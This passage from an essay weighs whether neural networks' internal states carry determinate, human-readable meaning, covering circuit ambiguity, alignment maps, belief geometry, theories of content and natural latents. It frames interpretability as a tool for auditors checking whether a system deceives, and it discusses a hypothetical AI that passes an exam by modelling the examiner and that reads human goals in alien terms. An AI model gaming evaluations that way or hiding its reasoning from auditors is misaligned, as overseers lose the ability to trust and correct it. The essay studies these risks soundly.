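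Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a reason to prefer it. In Dennett's account, a pattern is real if describing the data with its help takes less space than listing the data. Dennett illustrates this with images of black and white bars in which some of the dots have the wrong colour. Suppose such an image has 900 dots. A complete list takes 900 bits, one for each dot. The alternative is to describe the bars, which takes very little, and then list the exceptions. With the most efficient code, the exceptions take about this much:

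| Share of dots with the colour flipped at random | Bits needed for the exceptions |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

The bars are a real pattern even when a quarter of the dots are wrong, because describing the bars and then listing the wrong dots still takes less space than listing every dot. When half the dots are wrong, describing the bars saves no space, and the pattern is no longer there.

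Putnam's rock fails this test. The labelling lists which letter each minute gets, so it is as long as the run it supposedly explains, and it doesn't predict what the rock will do at 12:08. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a related proposal by Millhouse to judge a mapping by the length of the shortest program that can derive the computational description from the physical one.

However, Dennett allowed that the same data can contain more than one real pattern. Two observers can find different patterns, each with its own exceptions, and both patterns can shorten the description of the data. He thought two accounts of a person's beliefs could differ in this way, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

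### A small network with 45,000 explanations

Interpretability researchers use tests that are stricter than Putnam's labeling. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations pass them in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ.

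There are several ways to compute XOR. One procedure checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first answer is yes and the second is no. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either answer is yes. Only the first procedure has an intermediate result that means "both inputs are 1".

Méloux and colleagues searched a network for every part that still computes XOR when they remove the rest, and found 85 of these parts, called circuits. On average, they found 535.8 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. That made about 45,500 readings in total. In a second search, they started from two candidate procedures and looked for neurons that matched the procedures' intermediate results. A match was perfect if copying the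 neurons' values from one run into another had exactly the effect the procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. Interventions like this can reveal that a neuron is idle, but here they didn't rule out either procedure.

When the number of neurons per layer went from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. None of the trained networks had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Selecting for simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one either.

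There are probably so many readings partly because the task is so simple. Apart from some added noise, two binary inputs allow only four cases, so there are few chances to rule out a wrong reading. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four, and then showed no clear further change. A language model performs far more than four tasks, so perhaps very few readings would fit everything it does. Méloux and colleagues respond that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This suggests that size alone doesn't remove the problem, but the larger network also had only one simple task, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on more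 varied tasks would.

They also ask whether it matters if more than one explanation fits. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. A researcher could likewise accept several explanations of a network if every surviving one helped to predict and control it. An auditor could accept them too, if they agreed about whether the system was deceiving anyone. But the explanations of XOR disagree about whether any state means "both inputs are 1", so agreement on the important points isn't guaranteed.

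### A mapping that fits any network

Networks often spread a single variable across many neurons. To find it, researchers translate the activations into new coordinates with a function called an alignment map, then swap the values of those coordinates between runs. The usual maps are linear and do little more than rotate the space of activations so that a direction running across several neurons lines up with one new coordinate. But the definition of a match doesn't require the map to be linear.

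Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any procedure for a task matches any network that performs the task. The theorem needs some further assumptions:

- It must be possible to list the inputs, as it is for strings of text.
- Different inputs must produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer must have some state that leads to each possible output.
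- The network must be large enough to fit the procedure's variables in the right order.

Roughly, the theorem holds because each state identifies the input that produced it. An unrestricted map can therefore compute what the procedure would do and select a state that makes the network give that answer. The map carries out the procedure, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinguishable. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the theorem is a stronger version of the old triviality arguments. It is closest to Putnam's claim about systems with the right inputs and outputs.

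Sutter and colleagues then tried to find such maps in practice. In one task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The procedure's one intermediate variable recorded whether the giver was named first or second. The researchers tested it on four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task.

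With non-linear maps, the procedure perfectly matched untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. In the largest model, the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once training was complete. The theorem assumes that the network performs the task, which the untrained models don't, so in this respect the experiment goes further than the proof.

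The experiments fall short of the proof in other respects. In a different task that tested whether pairs of objects match, one candidate procedure copied the first object and did the rest in a single step. This procedure never matched much better than 50% with any map, probably because the maps were too small. And when the test used names that the researchers had not used to fit the map, the match between the Pythia models and the naming procedure broke down. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find one that works on new inputs.

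### What justifies a restriction?

The natural reply is to allow only linear maps. The claim that a network follows a procedure is then informative again, because it can be false, as it should be for an untrained model. But this restriction assumes that networks store information along directions in the space of activations, and a linear search will miss anything they store differently. This is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they too may supply part of the answer. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, raise a similar worry because they can produce plausible-looking features from random networks.

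The evidence for the linear assumption is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention a small network that does this, trained to repeat sequences, but they know of no large pretrained language model in which anyone has shown that a non-linear representation plays a causal role. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that concepts seldom line up as neatly in real networks as simple theories predict. In one training run, a measure of this alignment rose, fell, and then levelled off well below its maximum.

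A better reason for the restriction is that a later layer can easily read information stored along a direction, because each of its neurons starts by taking a weighted sum of the earlier activations. So a linear reading is more likely to describe something the network can use, while a very complicated map may describe something only the interpreter can compute.

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that receives two pairs of objects and determines whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The circuit stores only the final answer and whether the first pair matches. An interpreter can still deduce whether the second pair matches. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is no, the second pair doesn't match. With a complicated enough map, the circuit counts as following a procedure that checks each pair separately, although nothing in it checks the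 second pair alone.

They accept that the circuit implements this procedure in a minimal sense, but say that not every implementation explains what a system does. Good explanations also predict behaviour in untested cases. Suppose a child can do this task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she does it by checking each pair separately, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A reading that only fits her past answers would give no reason to expect this.

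This is probably the best justification, because the interpreter doesn't control whether a reading works on new cases. The maps that failed on unfamiliar names show that the test can detect an artificial reading. But several readings might pass it equally well. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the maps between a given network and a given procedure are not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is. Geiger and colleagues think the right restriction may depend on what the interpreter wants to explain. Two people with different aims could then properly choose different readings, so meaning would be less fixed than the determinate-meaning position claims.

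### How much the relations between neurons settle

Perhaps a network's own structure rules out most readings. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, proposes a way to measure this. The ambiguity of a representation R is

H(I|R)

where I is its interpretation. This is the uncertainty about the interpretation that remains for someone who knows the representation. The same string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the software that opens it, so its ambiguity is high. Lässig's interest is in consciousness, because the brain state of someone who sees a red square could not equally well be an experience of a green triangle.

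Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each digit, and then shuffled the output neurons. He tried to work out which neuron stood for which digit using only the relations between them. For each pair of neurons, he calculated how similar their incoming weights were. He averaged these similarities over five networks with known labels, then tried all 3,628,800 orderings of a new network's neurons to find the one that best fitted the average.

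| How Lässig trained the networks | Output neurons identified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 12% |
| Standard training | 38% |
| Training with dropout | 100% |

Guessing would give 10%. Dropout switches off some neurons at random during training, here 20% of those in the hidden layers. The networks trained with and without it recognised digits almost equally well, so good performance doesn't guarantee an unambiguous structure.

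Accuracy also depended on the number of neurons. With only two output neurons, the method did no better than chance, because the first is as similar to the second as the second is to the first. Swapping their labels leaves that relation unchanged, much as Quine's rival translations leave the evidence unchanged. With more neurons, a swap usually disturbs some of the relations, and accuracy relative to chance rose steadily up to the full set of ten. This is encouraging for determinacy, since a large network contains a huge number of relations.

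The 100% result still has limits. The output neurons were an easy case because the training procedure had assigned a digit to each of them, whereas nobody assigns meanings to the states in a network's middle layers. The method also relied on reference networks with known labels, so it measured only the ambiguity that remains once the interpreter knows that the network is about digits. Lässig replies that an interpreter may be able to recover the subject too. A separate classifier could tell networks trained on digits from networks trained on pictures of clothing with 99.8% accuracy when both used dropout. But that classifier had also learned from labelled examples, so getting a meaning from the relations still required information from outside the network.

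## Why might the internal states of a capable system have to mean something?

A network might be unable to perform its task unless its states carried particular information, even if many interpretations fit the network. The most precise argument for this comes from the mathematics of prediction. It applies to language models because they are trained mostly to predict the next token.

### What a predictor has to remember

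Suppose a process prints 0s and 1s. After a 0 it always prints a 1, and after a 1 it prints either symbol with equal chance, so part of its output might be 1101011101. In the long run, two-thirds of the symbols are 1s.

A predictor with no memory can do no better than give 1 a probability of 2/3 every time, and its average surprise is 0.92 bits per symbol. A predictor that remembers the last symbol does better. After a 0, the next symbol is always 1, so there is no surprise. After a 1, both symbols are equally likely, so the surprise is one bit. The average is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.67 bits. Remembering earlier symbols doesn't help, because pasts that end in the same symbol, such as 0110 and 1010, lead to the same possible futures.

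All pasts therefore fall into two groups, those that end in 0 and those that end in 1. An optimal predictor must be in different states after pasts from different groups, since a predictor in the same state makes the same prediction. According to *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009), which calls this the golden mean process, tracking the group takes log₂3 − 2/3 ≈ 0.92 bits of memory on average. The past and the future share only 0.25 bits of information, so the predictor must store more than three times as much information as its memory provides about the future.

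In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield extend this reasoning to any process whose statistics stay the same over time. They put two pasts in the same "causal state" if both give every possible future the same probability. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* proves that any other set of states that predicts equally well can split causal states but cannot merge them. A network that predicts as well as possible must therefore keep pasts from different causal states apart, however disorderly it looks inside.

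The theorem doesn't specify how a system must encode the information, though. A network could record the last symbol as a 5 or −5 in one neuron, or by whether the number of active neurons in a group of a thousand is odd or even. It could even encrypt the record, because any reversible code preserves the information. Block's conversation machine also satisfies the theorem, although it does no reasoning.

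The theorem therefore guarantees only information, the most permissive kind of representation. Prediction can supply some of what is missing, because a prediction can be wrong. Suppose a predictor built for the golden mean process has to predict fair coin tosses instead. After every 0, its state implies that a 1 will follow, which is false half the time. In *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025), what an agent's observations mean to it is based on its predictive model, which may be misleading.

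### Belief states in small transformers

In the golden mean process, the last symbol shows which state the process is in. In most processes the state is hidden, and a predictor has to work with probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats three steps, printing a 0, then a 1, then a random symbol. An observer who starts watching partway through doesn't know which step comes next, but can work out how likely each one is.

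| Symbols seen | Next step is the fixed 0 | Next step is the fixed 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after it is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The sequence 0, 1 can only be the two fixed symbols, so the next symbol must be random. The sequence 1, 0 is equally likely to be the fixed 1 followed by a random 0 or a random 1 followed by the fixed 0.

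The last two rows give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the symbol after that. Even a network that learns only to predict the next symbol would therefore do worse one step later if it treated them alike.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. The point moves with every symbol. For some processes, the places it can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

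Shai and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI safety organisation Simplex, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on sequences of As, Bs and Cs generated by a process of this kind with three hidden states. They calculated the belief that an ideal observer would hold after each input, then used linear regression to look for a flat plane in the network's 64-dimensional activations that matched those beliefs. The activations on this plane closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It remained when the researchers fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

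The researchers repeated the test on a process that prints two random bits followed by the XOR of the two. An ideal observer of this process has 36 possible beliefs, and the network represented them differently even though many give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's states closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

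This is good evidence that training a network to predict the next symbol can give it states that track a hidden process. But the evidence comes from a probe, and the researchers did not test whether the network uses these states to update its beliefs. They also note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms could produce the same symbols, but argue that every process has one minimal description in terms of its possible futures, and that the network's geometry matches that description.

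Solving a task perfectly doesn't require this geometry, either. Someone has hand-picked weights for a transformer that solves the XOR task perfectly, but no linear map recovers the beliefs from its activations. Since such a code is possible, something about training must explain why trained networks use a simpler one.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that training seems to favour codes that keep separate things separate. The researchers ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single stream of symbols, without telling the network that there were five processes. Each process needs three numbers to describe an observer's knowledge of it. A network that tracked every combination would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need only 5 × 2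 = 10. The trained networks used about 10, with each process in its own subspace, and larger networks with room for all 242 behaved similarly. When the researchers linked the processes so that separate tracking lost some accuracy, the networks still learned the separate version first and added dimensions later. Separate codes are what an interpreter would want, but this is a finding about how these networks learn and might not hold for every capable system.

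Even a trained network's states may not match the ideal exactly. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on the three-state process for 10 million steps each. Their predictions and their encoding of the ideal beliefs improved together. In a single run of 100 million steps, though, the encoding stopped improving, got somewhat worse, and then seemed to level off. A likely explanation is that a finite network cannot represent the ideal beliefs exactly, so further training moves it away from them and towards something similar that it can represent. An interpreter could say that the network holds the ideal beliefs with small errors, or that it holds slightly different beliefs accurately. The same choice arose with the network that judged one odd pair to be "the same".

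Natural language has too many hidden states for anyone to calculate the ideal beliefs. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) therefore searched for triangles and similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, without knowing what they would represent, and found 13 groups of features. If a group encodes a belief, the blend of its corners should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

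Only one of the five also responded better to interventions than the random groups. The corners of its triangle seemed to stand for text in the third, first and second person, but a second language model used as a judge could not reliably identify the second-person corner. The group's advantage also disappeared for points well inside the triangle, where the blend should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, which seems right. The step from toy processes to language is still the weakest part of the prediction argument.

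### Parts that have to read one another

Another argument is that training should favour internal codes that stay stable and that many parts of the network can read, which should also make them easier for researchers to read. In a transformer, each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Suppose an early layer marks plural nouns by shifting these numbers in a certain direction. Dozens of later components may come to rely on that mark, and a training step that replaced it would disrupt all of them at once. Training adjusts every part of the network only a little at each step, so a code that many parts rely on should tend to stay the same.

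Brains offer some support for this idea, since evolution did nothing to make them easy to study, yet they respond predictably to simple interventions. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that electric current in certain regions of a rat's brain was rewarding and changed its behaviour. Robert Heath reported similar effects in people in 1963. If evolution produced systems that respond so predictably to a crude intervention, readable designs may be common among capable systems.

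One objection is that brains face pressures that networks do not. A brain has to survive blows to the head and parasites that try to control it, so it needs redundancy, which may be why an electrode in roughly the right place works. An optimiser without these constraints might produce something more like the shortest possible program for a task. Such a program would be very hard to understand, and nobody could change one part of it without redesigning the rest.

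This accurately describes something that training is unlikely to produce, because training works by changing parts. Dropout also disrupts networks far more often than blows to the head disrupt brains. Resistance to parasites should make a brain harder to influence from outside, so it can't explain why electrodes work so well.

Lässig's digit networks partly support the argument, because dropout made it much easier to tell what their output neurons stood for. But dropout barely changed how well the networks recognised digits, so weak pressure towards readable codes need not make a network much less capable.

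The gap is bigger between what a network's own layers can use and what people can understand. A student can look at a string theorist's ideas and learn only that one is related to another. Researchers studying a network may be in the same position. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners of the same world converge on the same high-level concepts, but the legibility argument doesn't establish that.

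An approximate match between an internal state and a concept can also be misleading. Olds and Milner succeeded even though the brain regions they stimulated correspond only loosely to the everyday idea of reward. An auditor of a system more intelligent than any person would need a closer match, because a feature that means almost but not quite "deception" could fail in the cases that matter.

### Five conditions from theories of representation

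Both arguments leave open what it would take for a readable, useful state to have content. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) collect five conditions for this from competing philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all of them. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares. It learned from lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board.

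| Condition | What it requires | Evidence from language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | The state carries information about the world | Probes on Othello-GPT read whether each square is black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7% |
| Causal effect | The state helps to produce behaviour | Editing the board in Othello-GPT's activations changes the moves it predicts |
| Folk patterns of reasoning | The state affects behaviour much as a thought would | GPT-4, like people, decides whether an odd object is a mop more by its shape and use than by why someone made it |
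| Structural match | Relations between states mirror relations between things | After examples that link reds to numerical colour values, GPT-3 predicts the values for blues |
| Selection | A process like evolution shaped the state | Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce prediction error |

The evidence for different conditions comes from different systems. The mop and colour experiments tested only what GPT-4 and GPT-3 wrote, not their internal states. Othello-GPT comes closest to having a single internal state that meets most of the conditions, but its reasoning is in doubt. Later research suggests that it works out its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones.

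As Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge, structural match alone cannot settle what a state is about, because several sets of things can share the same structure. Lässig's networks with only two output neurons were the clearest example of this problem.

Selection matters most for the dispute because it can supply the missing standard for mistakes. On such theories, a state's function is whatever explains why selection kept it, and the state is mistaken when it fails to perform that function. Training differs from natural selection because it adjusts weights in the direction that reduces error instead of working on random mutations. Goldstein and Levinstein reasonably think this difference doesn't matter, since both processes lead to a clear distinction between normal and abnormal performance.

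The fact that pre-training selects only for success at predicting text doesn't seem enough to show that a language model's states should be judged by how well they predict rather than by whether they are true. Natural selection favours only survival and reproduction, yet the heart has the job of pumping blood, because that is how hearts help animals survive and reproduce. Othello-GPT's states help it predict legal moves by tracking the board, so tracking the board is likewise their job, and a state that represents a black disc on an empty square is wrong.

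The same reply is less convincing for ordinary text. In Othello, the legal moves depend strictly on the board, but people write many false things, and a model that predicts their writing well has to anticipate common errors as well as facts. A state that helps a model continue a conspiracy theory may work perfectly for prediction even though the theory is false.

Goldstein and Levinstein also report failures. Some models that had learned a statement of the form "A is B" could not supply "B is A", and models of GPT-4o's generation could not solve simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle in which two people work out a third person's birthday. These results come from older models and do not show what current ones can do. They suggest that, at least in those models, representations depended more on context than a person's beliefs normally do.

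Systems can also meet these conditions to different degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent, and a quartz watch arguably does too. The vibrations of its crystal carry information about the time and drive the display, and a manufacturer selected the crystal for that purpose. Language models meet the conditions much more fully than either, which is a good reason to say that they represent things. But if there is no sharp line between having content and lacking it, whether a system has content is less definite than the determinate-meaning position suggests. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act, and they consider the evidence on those dispositions inconclusive.

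### Content that depends on history and surroundings

Several theories behind the five conditions have the awkward consequence that a state's content depends partly on facts outside the system. This view is called externalism. In his best-known argument for it, Putnam imagines a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could be in the same internal state as someone on Earth, yet the two would mean different liquids by "water".

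Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply externalism to AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They take theories that explain the content of human thought and speech by its history and surroundings, remove the parts specific to humans, and apply the rest to machines. On their view, an AI system's states can have content because of where the system came from and how people use it, even if its internal structure looks nothing like a mind's. Their more recent work, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, argues directly from what language models can do, such as answering questions, to the conclusion that the models have beliefs and desires.

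If externalism is true, a network's internal states can have meanings that cannot be found by examining the network alone. Two networks could have identical weights even though one learned from reports of ships entering a real harbour and the other learned from video game reports that happened to match them word for word. Given the same prompt, the two networks would have exactly the same activations. An externalist would still say that the first network's states are about real ships and the second's are not, even though an auditor with every weight and activation could not tell which network was which.

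This means that the meanings of a system's internal states cannot be read from its internals alone, but an investigator may still be able to find them by also examining the training data and the system's uses. Developers are better placed to do this than biologists, who have to guess at the conditions in which an animal evolved.

It is less clear whether text gives a system enough contact with the world. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. One islander then invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't understand what a catapult is, because it has only ever had access to the messages.

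Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided about the octopus, but they reject the simple argument that a system without senses has no connection to things. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model. A state also doesn't have to be an effect of the thing it represents. A barometer's reading represents an approaching storm, but a fall in air pressure causes both. A sufficiently capable octopus might also form hypotheses about what causes the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. The belief-geometry experiments show a modest version of this, since transformers trained only on symbols came to track the hidden process that produced them. Many current models also take in images, so the objection doesn't apply to them in the same form.

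The part of content that depends on the outside world may matter less to an auditor than it seems to. The two harbour networks respond identically to every prompt, so knowing which one learned from real ships would not help an auditor predict what either will do. Chalmers argues that mental states also have "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the system. An interpreter can replace "water" with "the clear liquid around here", which fits the thoughts of people on both planets and explains their behaviour equally well. But an interpreter who ignores a system's history gives up one of the better ways to choose between readings that all fit the same activations.

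### From concepts to propositions

Chalmers thinks theories of content could eventually support a practical tool for what he calls "thought logging". The tool would take the computational facts about an AI and relevant facts about its environment, and list the AI's goals and judgments as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then the judgment, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

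Chalmers compares this to a problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which was how to work out what a man named Karl believes and wants from all the physical facts about him. Nobody knows all those facts about a person, but researchers come close to knowing them about a neural network. They lack a theory for getting from the physical facts to the beliefs. Most current theories combine two principles: a state represents what it carries information about, and it represents what it leads the system to act on. Chalmers accepts that neither principle is enough alone and that no complete theory exists. A complete log of a system's attitudes might be impossible, since anyone who believes one thing arguably believes endless trivial consequences of it. A practical log would list only the most important attitudes.

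One objection is that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs to log. Chalmers replies that the project can use broader notions that don't require a mind. In this broader sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70, whether or not it believes anything. This avoids a long argument about consciousness, but it sets a much lower standard. A meaning-agnostic could accept that a language model has states in the thermostat's sense and still doubt that the model has anything like a plan.

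Another objection is that the algorithm already explains everything the system does. Chalmers agrees that it might in principle. But people would struggle to follow such an explanation. It would also give no reasons for the system's actions and would miss patterns that an account in terms of goals would capture.

The most specific difficulty is that a network may contain concepts without combining them into propositions. "Greg lives in Italy and Ann lives in France" uses the same concepts as "Greg lives in France and Ann lives in Italy", so a list of the active concepts would not distinguish them. Nor would it distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans". Giving each proposition its own feature would not solve the problem, because there are far too many propositions.

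The two sentences call for different answers to the question of where Greg lives, so by the prediction argument, a model that answers correctly must be in different states after reading them. The information about which name goes with which country must be somewhere in the model, and Chalmers describes research by Feng and colleagues that found it in simple cases. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which of them belong together. A matching name and country have similar values in a particular subspace of the network's activations. The researchers could combine the probes' outputs into statements such as "Greg lives in Italy", but the method works only for kinds of statement that they specified in advance.

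Other experiments found something less than a full belief. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when they asked it to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, it did not name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome would have made the connection in both directions.

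Attitudes such as goals are even harder to identify. Researchers can build a probe for beliefs about an Othello board by comparing activations with the real board, because they know where the discs are. They have no such record of a system's goals, and a log that misses the goals would leave out what an auditor most wants to know.

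## Would the meanings be ones that humans can grasp?

A log of a system's beliefs and goals is useful only if people can understand the entries, but the system's states could stand for things that no human has a concept of. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* compares this possibility to a modern physicist arriving in the year 500 with some electronics. A correct explanation of how the devices work would exist, but nobody living then would have the ideas needed to follow it.

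The essay gives several reasons to expect an advanced system to have concepts unfamiliar to humans. People sort the world partly according to their own needs and senses, so a different kind of learner might sort it differently. There may also be more useful concepts than ours, and training for accurate prediction would favour them. But the risk probably depends on the subject. Physicists have replaced their basic concepts several times since ancient Greece, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. There may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people already use. The essay therefore concludes that an advanced system would probably share our concepts of everyday objects but go beyond our theoretical ones.

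The natural abstraction hypothesis, that different learners converge on the same high-level concepts, is more optimistic. Part of the case for it is mathematical.

### What two minds must have in common

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one mind can be sure that another mind's concepts contain its own. A "latent" is a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. For example, if someone rolls a possibly loaded die 1,000 times, the latent is the die's bias, meaning the chance of each face.

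Divide the rolls into two batches of 500. The bias is a *natural* latent because it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation.** The bias explains everything the batches have in common. Once you know it, seeing one batch tells you nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either batch is enough to work out the bias. If the die shows a six half the time, each batch will contain about 250 sixes, and rarely fewer than 225 or more than 275.

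Other variables meet only one of the conditions:

| Variable | Does it explain all that the batches share? | Does each batch reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bias | Yes | Yes, approximately |
| The bias and the result of the first roll | Yes | No, because the second batch says nothing about the first roll |
| Whether six is the likeliest face | No, because many sixes in one batch still suggest many in the other | Usually |

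Now suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the rolls, and that each has a variable that explains everything the batches share. Alice's variable is the bias. Bob never thinks about chances, and his variable describes where the weight sits inside the die. Wentworth and Lorell prove that whatever variable Bob uses, it must determine Alice's. Anything the batches share has to come through Bob's variable, and they share the bias because each batch reveals it by itself.

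The guarantee holds only for natural latents. Bob could use a complete record of either batch as his variable, so it has to be possible to work out Alice's variable from either record alone.

The theorem also allows for small errors. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, so knowing one answer leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first answer to within about 0.12 bits. A more useful natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable region of the gas, and once you know it, the movements of molecules in one region give you almost no information about those in a distant one.

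This answers Quine by identifying concepts that stay the same when the internal scheme changes. However, natural latents don't exist for every set of observations, and the two minds must make the same predictions about the subject, so the theorem doesn't apply where a system predicts much better than people do. The theorem also guarantees only that the system's variables determine any human concept that is natural. The system may have other concepts that ours don't determine.

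The theorem's biggest limit is that "determines" refers only to information. Bob's record of 500 rolls determines the bias even if Bob has never worked it out, just as an idle neuron can carry a subtotal that the network never uses. The calculation from his variable to hers could also be as complicated as the unrestricted alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied. Wentworth and Lorell expect more than the theorem proves. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what the observations share, so a system with limited capacity should tend to represent it. This argument seems plausible, but it is informal.

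### A mind that thinks in quantum fields

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, suggests that the natural abstraction hypothesis is his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2022 described an AI's thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at perhaps 10–20%. If he is, Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe is a reasonable estimate, because nobody could reliably express human instructions or values in the system's terms.

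In the comments, Wentworth illustrates the worst case with an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. People are made of quantum fields, so the model contains people, but the AI never reasons with the concept of a person. It could pass a written exam without thinking about the subject, by predicting which marks on the paper would lead the examiner, modeled as a physical system, to award a pass. Its internal states would have definite content, but they would be about the values of fields.

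The commenter ozziegooen doubted that this would matter. A physics graduate can solve a school mechanics problem without relativity, so an AI with better concepts could presumably use ours when asked. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, replied that the AI would have no reason to use our concepts if its own model predicted everything better. He added that the AI would understand its goal in its own terms. If people told it to run a company in a way they would accept, its idea of "accept" might match theirs in familiar cases and differ widely in new ones.

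Another commenter, dxu, thought the trouble would start when no human was present. While someone is there to approve or object, the AI can predict what that person will do, but otherwise "what a person would accept" depends on whatever substitute the AI learned in training. Ebenezer Dukakis objected that an AI trained to predict a philosopher's writing would get constant practice at extracting the philosopher's opinions from its quantum model.

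Dukakis's point is a good reason to think that such a system could translate into human terms. But the system could translate very well and still plan in other terms, and an auditor who reads internal states needs to know the concepts it plans with. A better reason for optimism is that no real system would have enough computing power to simulate the world in quantum fields. It would have to summarise, and natural latents are good summaries.

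Yudkowsky's reply was much more moderate than his 2022 statement. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts about action, and the largest in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. One of his examples is "easy to understand", a concept that an AI with nothing like effort might lack. Such an AI might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. He considers human values heavily reflective too.

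One commenter answered that predicting people requires a model of what goes on inside them, so an AI that predicts them well should represent human values fairly explicitly. Dukakis said that he could learn what an extraterrestrial species finds easy without using the mental machinery he uses to reflect on himself. Both replies seem right about how a system would represent humans, but they give less reason to think that it would represent its own reasoning in terms we share, which is what an auditor most wants to read.

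Yudkowsky guessed that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether training can give an AI any intended goal. Wentworth doubted this, because he also doesn't expect current training methods to give an AI an intended goal.

### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

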